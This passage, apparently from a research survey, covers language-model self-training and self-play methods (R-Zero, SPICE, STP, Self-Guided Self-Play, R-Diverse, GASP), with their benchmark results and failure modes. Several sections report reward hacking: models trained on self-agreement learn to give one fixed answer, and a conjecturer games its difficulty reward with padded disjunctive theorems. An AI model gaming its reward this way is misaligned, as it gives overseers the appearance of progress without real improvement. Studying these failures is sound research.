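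If the right answer had started at 45% and the wrong one at 40%, the same training would have raised the right answer to 87%. Majority-vote rewards therefore help on questions where the right answer is already the most common, and do harm on the others. If the right answer is the most common on 70% of a fixed set of questions, training on that set should move the model's accuracy towards 70%, which the untrained model could have reached by majority vote. Accuracy can rise above 70% only if practice on some questions improves the answers to others.

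Shafayat and colleagues studied this kind of training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, their project is one of several in which the gains stalled or reversed when training continued for many rounds.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes an extreme case that Kumar and colleagues reported in 2025. After long training with a reward for agreement among their own answers, models learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer, which earns the full reward because the answers always agree.

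### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, combined majority voting with a proposer that writes the questions. They started with two copies of one language model, a Challenger and a Solver, and repeated four steps:

1. They trained the Challenger to write mathematics questions on which about half of the Solver's answers agree with the most common one. A penalty discouraged near-duplicates.
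2. The Challenger wrote 8,000 questions and the Solver answered each of them ten times. The most common answer became the question's label.
3. They kept the questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers matched the label.
4. They trained the Solver to give the labelled answers.

The filter in step 3 removes questions on which the answers are so scattered that the label is probably wrong. Without it, the Solver's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, almost to its starting level. But the filter also removes every question on which eight or more answers agree, and these have the most reliable labels. Majority votes have a basic difficulty here, because a question gives a strong learning signal when the Solver's answers are divided, which is also when the vote is least trustworthy. The question in the worked example, to which the Solver gives the same wrong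 answer 45% of the time, would usually pass the filter.

R-Zero nevertheless worked well for three rounds. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, rose from 42.6 to 49.1 on seven mathematics tests. Training the same model on human-labelled mathematics problems gave 49.0. In the paper's table of results, the model's average on general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2 with R-Zero, though the abstract gives a larger gain.

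To find out how accurate the labels were, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the truth. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the figures are approximate. They also allow a rough estimate of the generation-verification gap, on the assumption that the Solver from the start of each round cast the votes:

| Round | Accuracy of the Solver's own answers | Accuracy of the majority labels | Gap | Mathematics average after the round |
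|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 79% | 31 points | 48.1 |
| 2 | 53% | 69% | 16 points | 48.4 |
| 3 | 45% | 63% | 18 points | 49.1 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the gap was largest. In a fourth round, the average fell to 46.5.

The labels got worse partly because the Challenger succeeded in writing harder questions. The Solver from the end of round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. As the questions got harder, the vote was wrong more often. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it can check a hard proof as reliably as an easy one.

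Larger models improved for more rounds before declining. A version with 0.6 billion parameters did best after one round, and one with 1.7 billion did best after two. Both were still well above their starting scores after four rounds.

R-Zero may also have damaged the Solver in ways its scores didn't show. Huang and colleagues trained the Solver on human-labelled problems after each round of R-Zero. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.3 when this training followed the second round but only 49.6 when it followed the third, although the third-round model had the higher score before the extra training. An 8-billion-parameter model didn't show the same drop.

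A more independent verifier doesn't always give better results. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Absolute Zero, which uses a code executor to check Python puzzles, scored 46.4 in mathematics, lower than R-Zero with the same starting model. R-Zero's questions are closer to the skill being tested, which may make up for some wrong labels over a few rounds.

### Longer runs

Four rounds is a short time in which to judge whether self-training can continue. The researchers behind *When Updating Stops Being Learning* ran six methods for 15 rounds each, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. All six improved and then got worse. Here are three of them:

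| Method | What marks the answers | Best accuracy | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | Correct answers | 43.0% (round 4) | 28.9% |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | 48.3% (round 9) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 48.7% (round 9) | 44.3% |

The paper's main text uses the name R-Zero for the basic loop, but the appendices list R-Zero separately and describe the basic loop as a simpler program that marks answers against the correct ones. It is unclear how that program could have had correct answers to questions a model wrote. The percentages are also far below the 68% the paper reports for the untrained model on a standard set of similar problems, so they presumably come from a different test procedure and are comparable only with each other.

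If the appendices are right, wrong labels can't fully explain the decline, because the method whose verifier was least independent declined the least. The basic loop also narrowed, as the models in Yue and colleagues' experiments did. Between rounds 4 and 15, its pass@8 fell from 75% to 56%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

Lin found a steeper rise and fall in a model scored by a program grader. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming tasks, and the share it solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. These figures come from a single run, but shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes showed the same pattern.

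The training algorithm accounted for some of the damage. In a series of ten short training stages, replacing a basic form of reinforcement learning with GRPO raised final accuracy from about 12% to 21%. But under both algorithms, accuracy fell by an average of about 17 points from its peak in a stage to the end of that stage. A sound verifier is therefore necessary but not sufficient for continued learning. A proposer can also exploit its own reward even when the verifier works perfectly.

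*MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model trained on images and text, without any outside data, was still improving after five rounds. But five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, since R-Zero improved until round nine in one of the experiments above.

### Measuring how much is new

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* explains the rise and fall with a measure called *learnable information gain*. After each round, the researchers train a small separate model on the questions and answers from that round. They then test how well it predicts the next round's text:

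gain = average loss on the new round's text − average loss on the previous round's text

If the small model's average loss is 1.2 on the text it trained on and 1.5 on the new text, the gain is 0.3. If the new questions and answers are much like the old ones, the two losses are about equal and the gain is close to zero.

In the basic loop, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before the peak. The proposed explanation is that by then the model has seen everything the loop can produce and mostly trains on answers it already gives often, which makes its less common correct solutions even rarer.

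The name of the measure promises more than the calculation can provide. The small model finds text surprising whether it is true or false, so a round full of new mistakes would score well, and so would random strings that nobody could learn from. The gain can also be zero when the text has changed. If the small model fits the previous round's text perfectly,

gain = D(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

where D is the divergence between the two rounds' text and H is the entropy. If the new text differs from the old by 0.2 but is also less varied by 0.2, the two terms cancel. A gain of zero may therefore mean that the loop is repeating itself or that its output is narrowing.

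The evidence also comes from a preprint that promotes its own remedy, ATRI, which gives more weight to surprising questions and answers and stops training when the gain has stayed low for two rounds. ATRI raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 50.2 to 53.6, and the stopping rule alone produced 2.3 of those 3.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from ending self-training in time, which doesn't help a learner meant to keep learning indefinitely.

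Using the gain to decide when to stop worked slightly less well than stopping when accuracy on test problems no longer improved. Across the six methods, the average was 46.3% with the gain, 47.0% with test accuracy, and 39.0% when training ran through all 15 rounds. But the gain requires no problems with known answers, so it could be useful in subjects where such problems are scarce.

The researchers then added questions from outside collections, without their answers, and the average rose from 53.6 to 55.7. The model still produced and marked the answers itself, so the loop had been held back partly by a lack of new questions to practise on.

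### Replacing old data or adding to it

A training loop can also deteriorate when the learner doesn't judge its own answers. In *model collapse*, models lose accuracy and variety as each new one learns from the output of the one before it.

Suppose one word in a thousand in some human text is "heron", and a model learns from a sample of a thousand words. There is a 37% chance that "heron" doesn't appear in the sample. If the model never uses words it hasn't seen, its output won't contain "heron" either, so the next model, trained on that output, can't learn it. Common words last much longer than rare ones, and the text becomes more uniform with each round of training.

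This happens if each model's output *replaces* the earlier data. If the new text is instead *added* to the human text, every later model can still learn "heron". *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites 2024 work for both results. Shumailov and colleagues were among those who demonstrated the collapse, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues were among those who found that keeping real data can prevent it.

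Like the first case, R-Zero writes a new set of questions every round, but the majority vote and the filter select what it learns from. Results about models that simply copy their own output therefore don't apply to it directly. Like the experiment with outside questions, though, those results suggest keeping some material that the model didn't write.

### Taking answers from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with systems like R-Zero. The model's factual mistakes build up as it trains on its own questions and answers, and the proposer can't ask about anything the solver doesn't know, because both have the same knowledge.

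SPICE deals with both by basing the proposer's questions on documents. A single model acts as proposer and solver. As the proposer, it sees a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question and an answer taken from the passage. As the solver, it must answer the question without seeing the passage. The proposer's reward is highest when four of the solver's eight attempts match the answer from the passage.

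For example, one passage gave the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it generated a question about how far a planet must be from its star if a moon of a given size and distance exactly covers the star in an eclipse. The solver had to calculate the distance from the proportions, but the answer was still a number in the passage. SPICE's proposer can therefore generate questions it couldn't solve itself, as Absolute Zero's can.

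Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with R-Zero and Absolute Zero, running all three themselves. The scores are averages over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
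| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE was best with every starting model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it also beat a version in which a much larger model (32 billion parameters) wrote the questions and didn't change during training. That version scored 43.0.

Both the proposer and the solver improved during training. A solver saved at step 200 answered 55% of the questions from that stage but only 35% of those from the end of training. The final solver answered 85% of the questions from step 200.

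To test the documents' contribution, Liu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model without them. It scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 with documents in the same experiment. The model thus improved by roughly 5 points without documents, and documents added about 3 more. Those extra points could come from more accurate answers or more varied questions, and this comparison can't separate the two. The run also lasted only 640 steps, so it doesn't show whether documents prevent a later decline or only delay it.

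The documents bring human knowledge back into the training. No person marks the solver's answers, but the marks are reliable largely because people wrote the passages and got the facts right. People also chose which documents to include, and this choice affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general-reasoning documents, it averaged 44.4 in mathematics and 37.0 in general reasoning.

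Documents are also less independent of the model than they seem, because its original training data probably contained similar web pages, including their mistakes. Since the answer has to appear in the passage, SPICE can reward a model for finding a new way to reach an answer people have already written down, but it cannot grade an answer that nobody has found yet.

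## When self-generated tasks stop helping

Unlike SPICE's documents, a proof checker such as Lean's compiler can grade a new proof. This makes formal theorem proving a good test of premise 5, that getting better at self-made tasks makes a learner better at the tasks we care about. If the checker grades every proof correctly and practice still doesn't help with those tasks, wrong grades can't be the cause.

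### A prover that writes its own conjectures

A common way to train a theorem prover is *expert iteration*. The model attempts a fixed collection of theorems, trains on the proofs that a proof checker accepts, and tries again. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) shows how this stalls. In one experiment with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, a model made 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 statements it hadn't yet proved. Only 131 of the proofs were correct, so training on them had almost no effect.

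Dong and Ma's alternative, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), uses one language model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the model has already proved, its proof, and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related conjecture. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each unproved statement in the collection. The conjecturer trains on the conjectures that the prover proved in one to eight of those attempts, provided the proof uses the lemma.

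The conjecturer turned the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 into the harder statement that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. Expanding the brackets proves both. In the Isabelle experiment, the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures, so it had far more successes to learn from than in expert iteration.

Over 48 rounds in Lean, STP produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. Dong and Ma report that it proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, its main training collection, compared with about 13% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. Some of that gap could come from differences in starting models and computing power, but STP improved faster than expert iteration when both continued from the same saved model with the same number of attempts per round.

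The checker can't correct a badly written theorem. LeanWorkbook's statements are translated from problems written in ordinary language. Dong and Ma inspected 20 that STP hadn't proved and judged 13 unprovable. If that sample is typical, only about 54% of the collection is provable, and STP had proved roughly half of the provable statements.

Premise 5 requires the practice to help with other theorems too. With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP proved 65.0% of a test set of high-school problems and 23.9% of a college-level set. A model that DeepSeek trained from the same starting point by ordinary reinforcement learning proved 54.9% and 22.0%. STP proved 8 of 644 undergraduate competition problems, two more than the best earlier system.

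These comparisons don't show how much the conjectures contributed, so Dong and Ma also retrained the model with and without the proofs of its own conjectures. Including those proofs improved its results on tests of human-written high-school and college theorems by only about 2 to 3%.

### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof uses generated theorems for the narrower purpose of solving a particular hard problem. A language model writes variants of the problem, and the prover trains on them while it works on the original. Bailey and colleagues note that the model writing the variants is a fixed version of Google's Gemini, which doesn't learn from the prover's results.

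DeepMind's 2024 announcement, which Dong and Ma cite, reported that AlphaProof solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal standard, but this result doesn't show how much the variants helped. A fixed proposer also has an easier task here than in open-ended training, because it only has to supply useful variants until the prover solves one problem.

### Three roles and two rewards

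A conjecture can be true, new and hard without being worth proving. One of STP's conjectures was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma call this somewhat unusual but think it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

To discourage artificially complicated conjectures, STP discards the 20% whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements. This removes long statements with short proofs, but a long, ugly statement can still get through if its proof is equally long.

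Bailey and colleagues argue that such conjectures are the reason self-play reaches plateaus. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role to the usual two:

- The *Solver* tries to prove theorems.
- The *Conjecturer* sees a target problem that the Solver hasn't solved and writes a simpler theorem that should help with it.
- The *Guide* scores how relevant and how clearly stated the new theorem is.

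The Solver, Conjecturer and Guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Training updates the Solver and Conjecturer, while the Guide stays fixed.

The researchers chose 3,323 target problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, after removing many that earlier provers found easy and many that seemed impossible. In every round, the Solver makes eight attempts at each target and at each new theorem. The Conjecturer's reward is the product of a difficulty reward and the Guide's score:

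reward = (1 − s) × (relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Here, s is the Solver's solve rate on the new theorem. The difficulty reward is 1 − s, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the round. Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes assumptions its proof doesn't need and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's whole score is zero.

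For theorems without redundant assumptions, and outside the easiest 30%, the formula gives these rewards before training rescales them:

| New theorem | Successes in 8 attempts | Relevance | Complexity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, clear and hard | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Useful, clear and easier | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated, clear and hard | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Useful, convoluted and hard | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

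The formula therefore penalises a convoluted theorem more heavily than an irrelevant one, so keeping the theorems relevant depends in large part on the instruction to help with a particular target.

### How much SGS improved on ordinary training

Bailey and colleagues ran SGS for about 200 rounds, much longer than most earlier experiments, and compared it with the best of three methods that trained only on the target problems. A problem counted as solved once any attempt succeeded, so the score could never fall. The Solver's success rate within eight attempts also rose steadily, which suggests that it wasn't losing old skills as it learned new ones.

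Bailey and colleagues report that the fitted compute curve for SGS has an asymptote of 67.1%, which is 7% higher than the baseline's. The baseline would level off at about 60% if they mean percentage points, or about 63% if they mean a relative difference. SGS passed the baseline's fitted asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds, so its advantage wasn't only speed.

The measured gain is smaller than the fitted one. After 4 million generations (pieces of text produced by the model), the baseline had not solved 1,346 of the problems. SGS solved almost 10% of these, or about 130, but it took 8 million generations. Even if SGS also solved everything the baseline had solved, it would have reached about 63.5% of the whole set, below its fitted 67.1%.

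The baseline also scores zero on those 1,346 problems because the researchers selected the ones it had failed. A second run of the baseline, or another 4 million generations, would probably have solved some of them by luck. Without such a run, it is hard to say how many of the 130 depended on self-play.

The small model also ended up solving more of the problems than a version with 671 billion parameters, but it had 1,600 attempts per problem over 200 rounds, while the large model had only four. The result shows that long training can help a small model solve more problems, but it doesn't show that the small model had become the better prover.

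If the new theorems were useful stepping stones, the Solver should be able to learn from more of them shortly before it solves a target. Bailey and colleagues found this pattern in the last 300 targets that SGS solved. The pattern doesn't prove that the stepping stones worked, because a Solver that was improving for another reason would also be able to prove more of the new theorems over time. Removing parts of the method provides better evidence.

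### What happened when researchers removed each part

| Version | Result on the target problems | What happened to the new theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Best, with a fitted asymptote of 67.1% | They stayed similar to the targets in length and form |
| No Guide | Second, with a fitted asymptote of 65.5% | They became long lists of alternatives |
| Conjecturer doesn't learn | Third, but better than the baseline | Fewer and fewer were useful for training |
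| No target problems and no Guide | No better than the baseline | Many were hard but provable |
| CISPO as the Solver's training method | No better than CISPO alone | Almost none earned the Conjecturer a reward |

In the version without targets, the Conjecturer was asked to write theorems from any area of mathematics and was rewarded only for their difficulty. It learned to write many theorems that the Solver could prove only some of the time, and Lean checked the proofs. Premises 3 and 4 therefore held, but the Solver solved no more target problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that premise 5 can fail even when the others hold.

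A theorem prover can practise on true theorems forever without getting closer to proving the one it needs. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem, because it practised the same game it was supposed to win. The Solver may have become better at proving other theorems, but the experiment counted only the target theorems it proved.

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to write theorems whose conclusions had the form "A or B or C or D". These rose to over 80% of its theorems, compared with less than 10% of the target problems. Its average conclusion also grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The Solver had more provable theorems to train on than with the full method, but it solved fewer targets.

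A likely reason is that a list of alternatives makes an easy theorem look hard. Such a statement is true if any one of its parts is true. If only one of five parts is provable and the Solver picks a part at random each time, it will succeed in about a fifth of its attempts. This earns the Conjecturer a high difficulty reward, even if the provable part is trivial and the other parts add unpredictability without making the task more instructive.

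The collapse became visible after about 4 million generations, roughly halfway through the run. A shorter experiment could easily have ended before then, so a few rounds of good behavior from a proposer are weak evidence that it will keep behaving well.

The Guide clearly kept the theorems simpler, but its effect on the final score is less certain. When the researchers refitted the curve for full SGS to random halves of the data, the asymptote typically varied by 1.1%. Leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered it by 1.6%, about as much as the difference between 67.1% and 65.5%. The full method was ahead at every point in training, which favours the Guide, but these are single runs, and the targets made a much larger difference than the Guide.

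When the Conjecturer didn't learn, the Solver gradually ran out of things to learn from the generated theorems, and training became almost the same as practising on the targets alone.

This doesn't show that AlphaProof's fixed proposer is a mistake. Bailey and colleagues' model followed instructions poorly and initially produced a theorem in the required format only 51.5% of the time. Training can correct this in a Conjecturer that learns but not in a fixed one, so formatting may explain some of the difference between them. A stronger fixed model, such as Gemini, might also produce many more useful problems before the Solver catches up.

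When the Solver was trained with CISPO, its entropy collapsed as it had without self-play, and this stopped the Conjecturer from learning as well. Most theorems then had a solve rate of 0 or 1, which earns the Conjecturer no reward, so it couldn't learn which theorems were at the right level of difficulty.

The method that worked trained the Solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time, so training didn't keep reinforcing answers the Solver already gave reliably. When the Solver also had new theorems to practise on, its entropy stayed stable, which gave the Conjecturer more varied results to learn from. Bailey and colleagues think CISPO could also work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

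### The human judgment that remains

People supplied the target problems, which made the biggest difference in these experiments. During a long test run, the researchers also read the generated theorems, looked for flaws, and rewrote the Guide's instructions so that theorems with those flaws would score lower. One flaw listed in the final instructions is a conclusion with several unrelated alternatives.

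So it is not surprising that SGS produced few such conclusions. If the Conjecturer found another trick in a longer run, the Guide might score it highly until someone noticed. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the theorems that help will change as the Solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to recognise theorems that were soon followed by a solution to their target.

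Written criteria seem to matter for other judges too. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 150 cases where an answer's length, formatting or confident tone could mislead a judge. On average, the models preferred the right answer between 36% and 54% of the time without criteria, and between 64% and 84% with criteria for each case. Even with criteria, the models still made many mistakes that a learner could exploit.

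### Repetition that looks like variety

A proposer can keep writing clear tasks that all teach the same thing. Chen and Li point out that the number of theorems a prover can prove is a poor measure of its knowledge, because the prover could raise that number by proving ever more complicated arithmetic. They suggest also counting the theorems within a few steps of something the prover can already prove.

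Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems. The first prover's theorems are closely related, and four unproved theorems are one step away from them, for a total of ten proved or one step away. The second prover has three theorems in each of two areas, and eight unproved theorems are one step away, for a total of fourteen. Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that chooses new theorems to increase this total. A higher total would probably help a prover with unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't guarantee progress on a particular target, because the new theorems may not bring the prover closer to it.

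*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero, the system that uses majority votes to mark its own mathematics questions, often repeated earlier questions. R-Zero penalises questions for resembling others in the same batch, and by that measure its questions were becoming more varied. But the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

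The penalty missed this repetition because it didn't compare questions with those from previous rounds, and because it compared their wording instead of the reasoning they required. A puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits from their heads and legs, for example, can become a puzzle about cars and wheels without requiring a new method.

R-Diverse keeps a record of earlier questions and penalises the proposer for writing new ones that are too similar. To compare solution methods instead of wording, it has a model write a short Python program to solve each question, then measures how similar the programs are. It also mixes some old questions into the Solver's training so the Solver doesn't forget what it has learned.

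| Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on seven mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 |
| R-Zero, best round | 49.1 |
| R-Zero after five rounds | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse after five rounds | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse without the record of earlier questions | 49.6 |
| R-Diverse without comparing programs | 50.5 |

The results suggest that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline. Difficulty alone doesn't explain them, because R-Zero and R-Diverse both reward questions on which about half of the Solver's answers agree. But R-Diverse still uses majority votes as labels, so more varied questions could also have helped by keeping the Solver from repeatedly practising the same wrong answer. The experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of practising more skills.

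The Solver also trained for only 75 steps over R-Diverse's five rounds. Li and colleagues show the improvement lasts longer than R-Zero's, but their run was too short to rule out a collapse like the one Bailey and colleagues saw halfway through a much longer experiment. The method may be harder to use outside mathematics, since there is no obvious Python program for tasks such as writing a good short story.

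Human-written examples can increase variety from the start. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 instructions each and measured the effective number of different kinds. The best model without examples scored 12.0. Giving a model a whole set of human-written examples raised the score to 29.1, above the examples' own score of 20.0. So a proposer can go beyond the range of its examples, though this measure doesn't show whether the extra variety is useful.

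### Target problems in programming

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) tested whether target problems also improve self-play in programming. In *GASP*, they added targets to a system based on Absolute Zero. From 601 programming problems, they selected 146 that their 7-billion-parameter model couldn't solve in 100 attempts, even after several rounds of reinforcement learning.

For each target, the proposer first writes an easier problem with the same basic idea. The system accepts it only if the solver succeeds on 30% to 70% of its attempts. The proposer then writes a harder version of that problem, which the system accepts if the solve rate is between 10% and 50%. The proposer can't see the target during this step, which stops it from copying the target's surface features.

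As the solver improves, the easier problems can become more like the targets. GASP eventually solved some targets that none of the other methods solved. On 216 newer programming problems, it did 2.5% better than unguided self-play when the model had 20 attempts at each. If the 2.5% is in percentage points, the difference is only about five problems.

The benefit of targets therefore seems to carry over from Lean to programming, but the evidence for a large effect is weak. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 601 real problems did about as well as GASP on the new problems. GASP was slightly ahead when the model had many attempts. Real problems may be enough for general improvement over a short run, while self-generated stepping stones help most with problems the model otherwise never solves.

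Another option is to reward the proposer for the solver's learning progress on the targets themselves. Jana and colleagues describe SOAR (Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), which does this in mathematics. The proposer gets no reward for tasks that are hard but useless, so this approach comes close to making premise 5 part of the training objective. But measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation, and if the targets are extremely hard, the solver may fail them all both before and after practice. The proposer then gets no signal either, even if its tasks have brought the solver closer to a solution.
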